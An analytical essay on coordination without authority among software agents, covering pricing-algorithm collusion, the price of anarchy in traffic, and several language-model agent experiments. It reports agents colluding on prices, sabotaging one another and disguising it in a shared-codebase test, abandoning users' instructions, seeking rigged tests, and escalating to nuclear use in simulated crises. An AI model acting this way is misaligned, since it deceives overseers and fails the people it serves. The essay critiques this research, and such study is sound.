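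To find a slide in a paper, a reader can write out the steps of its argument and check which agents each step is about. Take this chain:

1. Agents in our simulation used up a shared resource.
2. AI agents without oversight can use up a shared resource.
3. Deployed agents without oversight will use up the resources they share.
4. Regulators should therefore require a licence for such agents.

The second step follows if it means only that some agents can do this. The third changes the agents and the verb, so it would need evidence about deployed agents. The fourth also needs evidence that licences would work and that their benefits would outweigh their costs. In real papers these steps may be pages apart, with "can" in the results and "will" in the introduction or recommendations.

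It also helps to ask how the author would respond if deployed agents shared a resource without trouble. An author who would answer that the model was only a thought experiment has to give up the third step as well. In their parody of the state of nature, Widerquist and McCall make the same demand of people who justify the state with a story they call fictional.

### Acting before there are field data

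Regulators sometimes have good reason to act before anyone has field data, because records of a disaster exist only after it has happened and some harms are hard to undo. Advice to wait also depends on an assumption, often with no model to support it, that little harm will occur in the meantime.

Regulators may not need a precise probability. Suppose a monitoring rule would cost $1 million a year and halve the chance of a market crash that would cost $50 million. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of a crash without it is above 4 per cent. The regulator then only has to judge whether the chance is above 4 per cent, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

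A model that shows a crash is possible shows only that the chance is above zero. If that were enough to justify a rule, anyone could defend any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, and opponents could reject it by imagining a disaster the rule might cause. Regulators need some reason to think the risk is high enough to warrant a rule. They can look for evidence before a crash occurs by checking whether deployed agents have the features that produce crashes in the model, for example whether many of them react to the same signal and how quickly a person could stop them.

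Misidentifying the game that agents are playing can also lead to the wrong remedy, such as fines where a message channel would be enough. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce the missing data, such as a temporary requirement to log dealings between agents. It is much weaker for a permanent licensing body, which would be expensive to set up and hard to abolish if the model turned out to be wrong.

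## Comparing models with field data: pricing software and road traffic

In petrol pricing and road traffic, researchers can compare models of agents without oversight against measurements of real systems. In the pricing model, sellers' programs keep prices high although nothing requires them to. In the traffic model, drivers choose their own routes, and theorists have proved a limit on how much time this can waste.

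### How a Q-learning program sets a price

The best-known simulated sellers use Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method that needs no description of the market. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can remember and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and then charging the price with the highest estimate in each later situation.

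After each round, the program revises the one cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ is the discount factor from the repeated games. Suppose the program charges 1.78, and the cell for that choice holds 6.00. The program earns 0.32, and the highest value in the next row is 6.20. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03. Q-learning is slow because each step updates only one cell.

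The program charges a random price almost every time at first, and then less and less often. If it always charged the price with the highest estimate, it would never test whether another price was better.

### High prices in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two such programs sell similar products to simulated customers. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of demand. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

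The results need two benchmarks. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price. At the monopoly price, about 1.93, the sellers' joint profit is as high as it can be. Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 per cent means full competition and 100 per cent means perfect collusion. In this market each seller earns about 0.22 a round at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price.

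They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the program. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the learning rate and the amount of experimentation. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85 per cent, which gives each seller about 44 per cent more profit than competition would. The gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

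High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so a claim that retaliation kept prices high needs a further check. Calvano and colleagues made one by removing the features that retaliation depends on. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest gains. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that the programs cared little about later rounds, the gain dropped to 16 per cent. About 12 points of that could come from the grid of 15 prices, which doesn't include the exact competitive price.

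They also forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically cut its own price to about 1.54 in response. Both prices then rose back to their earlier level, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then return to higher prices.

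### Margins at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the first large-scale field study of pricing software that learns from data. It examines German petrol stations, for which a public database records every price change. The software became widely available there in 2017, and its developers say most buyers let it set prices without human intervention.

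The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four signs they used:

- how many times a day the station changed its price;
- how fast it responded to competitors;
- how strongly its prices followed the price of crude oil;
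- how strongly they followed local weather.

For each sign, the researchers found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two signs fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To reduce the effect of such differences, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters helps stations with the cost. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) by about 15 per cent.

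Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent. If the software had only forecast demand better, it should also have raised margins at a station with no rivals, or at one that was the only one in its market to adopt it.

The timing also suggests learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing software. Once both had adopted it, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise.

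If margins had risen just as much at stations without rivals, collusion would have been a poor explanation, and the results would have contradicted the simulation. They didn't, so the study gives some support to the idea that pricing software can weaken competition by making undercutting pointless. It doesn't show that the German software learned this the way the simulated programs did.

### Too slow for a petrol station

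At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with the German market, where prices change about once an hour, so 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. The one-year delay in the German data covers about 8,800 price changes, or 1 per cent of the rounds the simulated programs needed. The delay fits the general idea that software takes time to learn, but it can't come from the same programs learning from scratch at petrol stations.

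Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer several replies. Profits start to rise long before the programs settle. Firms can also train their software in a simulation first, where 850,000 rounds take seconds. But a program trained with one partner may be unprepared for another. When the researchers paired programs from different sessions and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which could still be years if prices changed hourly.

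*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* finds that a more advanced class of algorithm can learn collusive pricing much faster in the same simulated market, and that each program's strategy is then a best response to the other's. This happens in only some of the runs. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a study in which programs using neural networks also learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learners. But when the researchers matched one of each, the faster learner exploited the slower one and the two did not collude. Rival petrol stations may well have bought different pricing software, so results for identical programs may not apply to them.

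### Results that depend on the program's design

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. This matters because even small changes to Q-learning can affect whether simulated programs collude. The survey cites work in which programs that experiment enough do not collude. When John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had short-sighted programs update their estimates for every price after each round, including prices they hadn't charged, prices fell to the competitive level.

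Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs can explore in different ways. They argue that programs learn genuine collusion if they try prices at random and update only their estimate for the price they charged. With this reply they answer the charge that their result was a mistake in learning, but they also concede that the outcome depends on a design choice. Outsiders don't know which choice commercial developers made.

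The number of available prices also affects the results. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, scored prices from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. With the amount of training held fixed, the average score fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues trained their programs until their behaviour settled, and still found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap suggests that the length of training makes a large difference. Sellers in real markets may also make other decisions alongside price. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) points out that most of the concern comes from models in which sellers choose only a price, while sellers on e-commerce platforms also decide how much to advertise.

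### Whether the programs punish at all

Some authors call any price above the competitive level algorithmic collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) explicitly uses this broad definition, but notes that collusion in the narrower sense requires the firms' joint behaviour to sustain the price. Calvano and colleagues claimed to find collusion in the narrower sense, citing the price war that followed a forced price cut.

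Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that evidence. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched learning off, and examined the finished tables. The high prices appeared again, and so did the price war, which made a one-round cut unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. Other tests fit punishment less well:

- **A forced price rise:** when one program had to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its own, much as it did after an undercut. This happened in 960 of the pairs. (Epivent and Lambin had reported the same pattern earlier.)
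- **Other starting points:** in 89 per cent of pairs, play led to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 situations. Prices would therefore have recovered after any disturbance.
- **An opponent that punishes:** they matched each program with a scripted seller that kept its price high until undercut and then charged the competitive price for good. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it.
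- **The best possible deviation:** they calculated the most profitable plan against each program's partner. It earned 17.5 per cent more than the program's own strategy, on average.

They conclude that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find a profitable way to undercut their rivals. If so, retaliation discourages a single, poorly planned price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts.

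The forced price rise is the weakest of these tests because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept, a strategy that punishes every departure from the agreed price would also react to a rise. The calculation of the best deviation is much harder to dismiss, and its result conflicts with the original study. Both programs played best responses to each other in about half the sessions of that study's main experiment, but in only one of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's 1,024 pairs.

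The 2026 study attributes the difference to Calvano and colleagues checking only for gains from one-step changes. But Calvano and colleagues say they compared each strategy with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which seems to cover longer plans. Training is another possible cause, since the 2026 study stopped most pairs after 2 million rounds whether or not they had settled. The best deviation still gained 10.4 per cent in pairs trained by the original rule, but there were only five of them. Running the 2026 calculation on the original sessions could resolve the question.

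The dispute affects what regulators should do. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it and flag any program that retaliates against price cuts. The test would flag these programs, but regulators might still be wrong about why prices are high. If the high prices depend on a particular pair of programs, a regulator could lower them by disrupting the pair. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned learning off and put together programs from different pairs, the programs scored only 0.13, compared with 0.67 with their original partners. They might learn to coordinate again if learning stayed on.

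It also affects how closely the simulation matches the German data. The simulated programs cut their prices when a rival raises its price, whereas German stations became more responsive only to rivals' price cuts. The stations' behaviour looks more like price matching, which Shell introduced in Germany in 2015, before the new software became common. Price matching can also discourage undercutting, so the broad explanation can still hold even if the simulated programs are a poor model of the software.

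### What the petrol data can't identify

A break in a station's behaviour doesn't prove that it bought software, and the estimates have changed as the researchers revised their method. In a 2020 draft, Assad reported that margins rose by 28 per cent where both stations in a two-station market adopted the software. The 2021 draft gave 38 per cent. It also used three signs of adoption instead of four and counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, against 20 per cent later. The average effect across stations was 9 per cent in both drafts and 15 per cent in the final version. In every version, margins rise only where stations have competitors, so that finding is more secure than any of the percentages.

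A brand's headquarters might also have changed its pricing policy in 2017 for some other reason, which would produce breaks at many of its stations and perhaps raise margins. Evidence from the stations without competitors partly counters this explanation, because a general decision to charge more should have raised their margins too.

Even if the researchers identified the adopters correctly, they don't know whose software each station used. If rival stations bought the same product, the supplier's program could have coordinated their prices using data from both. Tenants in the United States made a similar complaint in more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords. Coordination through a shared supplier would raise margins only where every station had adopted, as would coordination learned by separate programs. Only learned coordination would be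 evidence about agents without a common authority, because a shared supplier would be closer to a central planner. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out which kind occurred.

### Language models as sellers

The objection about learning time is weaker for language models, because they can read about pricing during training and need not start from random prices. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which language-model agents divided products between them or competed less without being told to. The group's companion paper applies their proposed remedy, public rules with sanctions, to a simulated market in which sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Anthropic's pricing game of August 2026 belongs to the same line of work.

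Such experiments could fill a gap left by Q-learning, because firms already deploy language models. But the German results are credible partly because they compare markets where every station adopted the software with markets where only some did. A similar study of language models would need data on which sellers use them and how prices change when a second seller in the same market starts using one.

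### The price of anarchy

Traffic researchers have instead asked how bad the outcome can get when everyone chooses for themselves. The price of anarchy is the total cost, usually travel time, at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. At equilibrium, no driver can arrive sooner by switching routes. If a network has several equilibria, researchers use the worst. A ratio of 1 means that a planner who assigned every route could save no time.

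The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example. Many drivers travel between two towns joined by two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it is never slower than the wide road. At equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road and spends 60 minutes.

A planner would divide the drivers evenly between the two roads. If a share x takes the narrow road, the average journey takes 60(1 − x) + 60x² minutes, which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then spend 60 minutes, the same as before, and half spend 30, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. Without the planner, the drivers on the wide road would all go back to the narrow one.

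*Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) traces the concept to work by Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou in 1999 and by Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos in 2002. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any network where each road's delay is a linear function of its traffic, however many roads and drivers there are. Pigou's two-road example reaches this maximum.

A short proof shows where the assumption about delays is needed. Suppose a road with traffic x takes ax + b minutes to drive, where a and b are not negative. Let f be its traffic at equilibrium and g its traffic in the best arrangement.

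1. At equilibrium every driver is already on a quickest route. If delays stayed at their equilibrium levels, no rearrangement could lower the total. Added up over all roads, f(af + b) is therefore no more than g(af + b).
2. For each road, g(af + b) equals g(ag + b) + ag(f − g). The first part is the road's cost in the best arrangement.
3. The product g(f − g) is at most f²/4, so the second part is at most af²/4. That is no more than a quarter of f(af + b), the road's cost at equilibrium.
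4. The total at equilibrium is therefore at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, which makes it at most 4/3 of the best total.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on linear delays. Real roads often slow gently at first and then sharply as they fill up, and traffic engineers commonly use a formula in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If Pigou's narrow road took 60x⁴ minutes, everyone would still use it at equilibrium. The best arrangement would send about two-thirds of drivers on the narrow road and cut the average trip from 60 minutes to 28. The ratio of those averages would be 2.15, above 4/3, and steeper delays would raise it further.

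### What commuters in Singapore lose

In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), Monnot, Benita and Piliouras used data on the daily journeys of thousands of students in Singapore to work out each student's route between home and school, whether they went by car, bus or metro, and what alternatives they had. They estimated the price of anarchy at between 1.11 and 1.22. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) describes this measure as an upper estimate, so the true ratio may be lower. At 1.22, perfect coordination would save 18 per cent of travel time, compared with 25 per cent at the theoretical limit of 4/3.

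The study tests whether people behave as the model assumes. Monnot and colleagues found that a typical student made much the same journey every day and could have saved little time by taking another route. This behavior is close to the equilibrium the model assumes, and the data could have contradicted that assumption. The data don't test the theorem itself, since a measured ratio of 1.5 would have shown only that Singapore's network didn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

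The ratio may also be low because the worst case requires a particular amount of traffic. In Pigou's original example with linear delay, if there were half as many drivers, they could all take the narrow road in 30 minutes. A planner could do no better, so the ratio would be 1. With five times as many drivers, most have to use the wide road anyway. The average is 60 minutes at equilibrium and 57 in the best arrangement, a ratio of about 1.05. *When is selfish routing bad?* studies this pattern in more general networks, including how fast the ratio approaches 1 as traffic grows. The figure of 4/3 is therefore an upper limit rather than a typical value to forecast for a city.

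### Laws and operators in both fields

Petrol stations and drivers both operate under authorities. Since 2013, German law has required stations to report price changes in real time so that motorists can find cheap fuel. The same rule lets pricing software track every competitor's prices, which makes retaliation easier. The law also forbids competitors to agree on prices, but Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm can adopt pricing software on its own without breaking competition law, even if prices then rise. No court would enforce a high price that two stations had settled on, so their dealings over price do resemble anarchy, although the state regulates the market in many other ways.

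Singapore intervenes in route choice more directly, by charging drivers for using congested roads. It has done so since 1975, according to a history cited in *Selfishness need not be bad* (2018), so the Singapore estimate describes drivers who already face a congestion charge. If drivers in Pigou's example considered a charge on the narrow road as bad as 30 extra minutes, the charge would produce the planner's division, because half of them would then prefer the wide road or be indifferent. To learn how much time Singapore's drivers would waste without the charge, researchers would need to compare the same roads with and without it.

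## Reading experiments with language-model agents

Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers used only the past prices and profits they had observed. A language model also responds to the wording of its instructions, so the researcher's description of the situation is part of the experiment. If researchers tell agents to be selfish and let them rob, any robberies don't reveal much. The list of permitted moves matters too, because agents can make peace only in ways the program allows.

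### Sovereigns built into the rules

Two attempts to reproduce Hobbes's argument in software show how much of the outcome these choices can determine in advance. The older one, *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), used Q-learning programs rather than language models. Four programs took turns moving around a grid of 16 squares. Each claimed the squares it crossed and earned a point per turn for every square it held. A program that entered another's territory gained 10 points, and the victim lost 25. With no authority over them, ordinary Q-learners invaded one another so often that in one test they scored little better than programs moving at random.

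Long then added what he took to be Hobbes's remedy:

- Each program learned from every other program's moves as if it had made them itself.
- After each round of turns, the programs voted on whether to defer to a sovereign. A majority bound all four to stay where they were and farm until the next vote.
- A successful vote paid every program a bonus (10 points in Long's account of the method, 15 in his results). A failed vote cost its supporters 10 points each.

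Long measured scores, invasions and successful votes over three trials of 250,000 steps. Invasions fell to zero, which is hardly surprising, since no program could invade after a successful vote and deferring earned at least as large a bonus as invading. The ordinary Q-learners also received the sovereign's bonus when a vote passed, but his set-up didn't let them learn from it. He tested his three additions only together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The thesis shows that a covenant holds if the designer rewards everyone for signing it and makes breaking it impossible, but it doesn't address Hobbes's problem of how people could get a covenant without such a designer.

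*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated the same story with agents run by a language model, GPT-3.5. The nine agents each started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, each agent could farm, trade, donate or rob. A robbery victim could resist or concede, and a victim who conceded became the robber's subordinate. No agent was subordinate to another at the start.

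In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in most detail, all the agents were under a single ruler by day 21. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39 per cent of actions before that point to 4 per cent after it, while farming rose from 48 to 74 per cent and trade from 13 to 23. Dai and colleagues say this closely matches Hobbes's prediction, but the prompts and the rules account for much of each stage.

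In the case of the war, the prompt described each agent as self-centred and as putting glory above self-preservation. According to the prompt, no ethical considerations applied, successful robbery often brings more food and status than farming, and an agent short of food would rob next. Scarcity gave the agents little reason to rob. A harvest was the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land produced an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what the agent ate. All nine agents would have had plenty of food if they had only farmed.

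The rules contributed even more to the emergence of a single ruler. A victim could not run away, call on neighbours or propose a truce between equals. Concession was permanent, and any subordinates of the agent who conceded came under the new superior too. Each concession therefore reduced the number of independent agents by one, and no move could increase it, so eight concessions would leave nine agents with one ruler. The prompt even included advice on when to concede, which was after many defeats by the same robber.

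Subordinates had to accept their superior's robberies, so resisted robberies would have become rarer whatever the agents were like. The fall in total robberies is slightly better evidence about the agents, although the prompt had also told rulers that robbing subordinates would bring them no fame.

Dai and colleagues tested the result by changing the numbers for traits such as aggressiveness, and found little effect. They count this as a sign of robustness, but also suggest the model may not respond much to individual words, in which case changing the numbers would be a weak test. Other changes had more effect. With a memory of one day, agents took more than 90 days on average to come under a single ruler. When the researchers restricted the model to its more likely words, agents submitted late or never, and at one setting they only robbed and resisted.

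Dai and colleagues reasonably call the simulation a "structurally Hobbesian" thought experiment. But they also conclude that its resemblance to Hobbes's theory indicates that language models could be used to simulate human societies. That conclusion needs evidence about human societies, and they compared the simulation only with a theory. GPT-3.5's training text very probably included *Leviathan*, or at least many summaries of it, which may explain the resemblance.

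### Sharing a limited resource

GovSim, by Piatti and colleagues, tests whether agents can preserve a shared stock of fish. The lake restocks itself as long as enough fish remain, and the agents can talk between catches, but nobody enforces a quota. All but the most powerful models of the time used up the stock, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication helped, as did prompting each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

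Much newer models can still overuse a shared resource. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This resembles the web-service game in the opening section, with agents that can write their own tools for flooding the service. But Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled. If its capacity was about 117, the flood wasted many requests but didn't reduce the amount of work done. If the capacity was several thousand, the agents did each other serious harm.

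The result also doesn't show that newer models are no better than the ones in GovSim, because Piatti and colleagues' agents could talk to each other, unlike Anthropic's. A fair comparison would test old and new models in the same simulated lake, with and without conversation. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

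### Why copies of one model act alike

Anthropic presents the flooded queue as an example of what can go wrong when many agents make the same choice. A language model computes probabilities for the next word from the text so far, samples a word, and repeats. Copies of a model with the same instructions, tools and history compute the same probabilities, so their choices differ only through random sampling, which has little effect when one continuation is much more likely than the rest.

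Agents can strongly favor the same choices even when their options are endless. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents in this group could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

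Similarity between agents affects whether they fail together more than how often they fail. Suppose ten agents each have a 5 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will almost never make it together. If they always make the same decision, all ten will make it 5 per cent of the time. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but a service that can cope with one faulty customer may fail when it has ten at once.

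Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. This result is some evidence against the hope that copies will cooperate because each can expect the others to act as it does.

But the example is weak evidence that similarity caused the defection. Anthropic doesn't report the payoffs, the number of rounds, or whether the agents knew which round would be the last. If they did know, standard theory predicts mutual defection between any two selfish players, however different they are. Mixing models in the same game would be a better test.

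Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. That is reasonable when the agents come from many suppliers, but it is less reassuring when a thousand customers use the same shopping assistant, because their agents share a model, a harness and most of their instructions.

### Sellers who match prices

Similar agents may also find it easier to collude. Anthropic put between three and eight of them in a market where sellers choose prices and all pay the same wholesale cost. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit, and no competition authority was watching. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

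This is stronger evidence of an agreement than the pricing studies usually have, because the agents put their agreement in writing. The agreement is also less surprising than it may seem, because language models learn from text that includes a great deal about cartels.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny. They could still see one another's listings on a public board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't establish that, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under full competition. We would need to know how far the matched price was above wholesale cost, and what the others did when one seller undercut them.

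### Incompatible instructions for one codebase

Anthropic based its most detailed experiment on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of a Claude model received instructions to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The instructions were incompatible, and no person was there to say which should prevail.

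Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, gave the agents four hours, and sorted the endings into four groups: one agent forcibly shut the others out of the machine, all but one gave up, everyone agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled.

All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged the others' work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 per cent) ended in a truce. In many of the truces, agents apologised in writing, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in.

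The 98 per cent figure counts episodes that ended in a truce. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others before reversing this and making peace. Someone deciding whether to give such agents access to a live system would want to know how many episodes included a lockout at any point, which the figure doesn't show. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

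A truce can also disappoint the people the agents work for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. A contest is better than sabotage, but a user might reasonably have wanted a say before the agent gave up the job.

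Three colleagues at one company could easily give such instructions by accident, and their manager could end the conflict with one sentence, so it would be a mistake to call this simply anarchy. The experiment is good evidence about what happens when an organisation fails to coordinate its own agents. It is weaker evidence about strangers' agents on the open web, which would have different aims and less access to one another's machines, but also no manager to ask.

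### Deadlines in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises, with no authority that could enforce a settlement. Each turn, the model on each side assessed the situation and predicted the other side's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match what it had announced. The 30 options were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

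In Payne's study, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one of those two games and a final nuclear warning in the other.

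The instructions also discouraged concessions. One leader's profile described a tolerance for risk, and at least one scenario warned a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Every game produced a winner, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". Refusing to concede would be more alarming in a game where both sides could do well by settling.

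Payne's comparison of games with and without deadlines is more useful, because the conditions change. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of all the open-ended games it played. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent and used the weapons every time. Both kinds of game took place under anarchy, so anarchy can't explain the difference. A known end might explain it, since nobody can retaliate after the last turn. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have contributed.

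Payne also thinks the results challenge structural realism, because GPT-5.2 lost the open-ended games despite having the stronger nuclear arsenal. But Waltz warned against using his theory to predict what a particular state would do, and a single crisis between two language models is even further from what he was trying to explain.

Each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The two copies of Claude finished in 7 turns, and the two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40. Payne attributes the short Claude game to the copies trusting each other's word, which let both escalate with confidence. But the GPT-5.2 copies also rated each other as highly credible. A simpler explanation is that a model's habits have more effect when both sides share them, though one game per model can't establish that.

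### Titles and real powers

These experiments compare agents under an authority with agents that have none only where the researchers had built the authority to succeed. Anthropic came close to an exception when it had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. In one version, the prompt named one agent chief executive and instructed the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad in every version.

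Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested agents' titles and actual power separately, since an agent with a title may have no power. Each of their worlds had six agents, running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, spent 3 a day plus a little for each use of the model, and dropped out at zero. The only source of new energy was three cybersecurity puzzles a day, which an automatic checker marked. Agents could talk, vote, stand for office and give energy away. The prompt told them to survive but didn't recommend how to deal with one another. The software enforced votes and energy balances, but nothing enforced promises.

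In half of the 12 main worlds, an elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the leader held the same office, but software assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang combined inequality of work and of energy into one inequality score from 0 to 1. The score was 0.085 higher where leaders assigned the puzzles, and those leaders gave themselves more of the work. But those worlds had about 2.7 fewer days on which no work was assigned, and the longest period anyone went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

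The evidence is respectable for such a small experiment. The effect appeared with both models, though it was more than twice as large with GPT, and the result exactly met the statistical threshold that Zhang and Shang had registered in advance. The agents' bargaining is also consistent with the effect. When the office controlled the work, candidates made ten promises of puzzles and agents traded a vote for a puzzle three times, but neither happened when it didn't. One candidate promised a supporter a puzzle, won, gave the work to three other agents, and later admitted breaking its promise.

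Zhang and Shang also varied the wording and the material consequences. Deleting the instruction to survive changed little. When they let agents carry on with no energy, gifts and loans fell to 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. The agents still competed for office because office still controlled the puzzles.

The claim that trade depends on productive work is less secure. It relies on a single world without puzzles, where agents exchanged 83 messages but no energy. Even with puzzles, 2 of the 12 main worlds had no transfers. Agents in the main worlds also did little productive work. They solved only 62 puzzles across all 12 worlds and lasted 11 days on average, while their starting energy alone would have lasted about 8 days at the rate they used it.

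### The same model in different settings

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a larger simulated town for 15 days. They work for Emergence AI, which Angelo (2026) describes in *Fortune* as a startup that makes AI for businesses. The company built the platform and has an interest in the conclusion that short tests aren't enough. Its project page, also titled *Emergence World*, presents the platform as the longer test that is needed.

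In each of four worlds, ten agents ran on the same model, with a different model for each world. A fifth world mixed all four models. The prompt, a constitution and the tool descriptions prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. The agents could pass rules and punish one another if 70 per cent of voters agreed, and no outside authority would do either. The researchers counted survivors, crimes and votes, among other things.

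| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332, of which 98 per cent in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate number |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, all dead within four days | Rose rapidly until the collapse | Few proposals, mostly approved |
| GPT-5-mini | None | Few | None |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose, then levelled off | Most of any world |

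These figures come from one run per world, although Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs gave the same general picture. The ten agents in a single-model world are copies of one model, so they aren't ten separate tests of it. Akkil and colleagues also describe the Claude world as having "stable deliberative governance", but by their own scale an approval rate above 85 per cent suggests that voters are passing proposals as a formality.

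They also write that if agents commit many crimes under identical rules, this would show that the model is responsible rather than its environment. Their mixed world suggests otherwise, because other agents are part of an agent's environment, and agents there behaved differently from agents running on the same model elsewhere.

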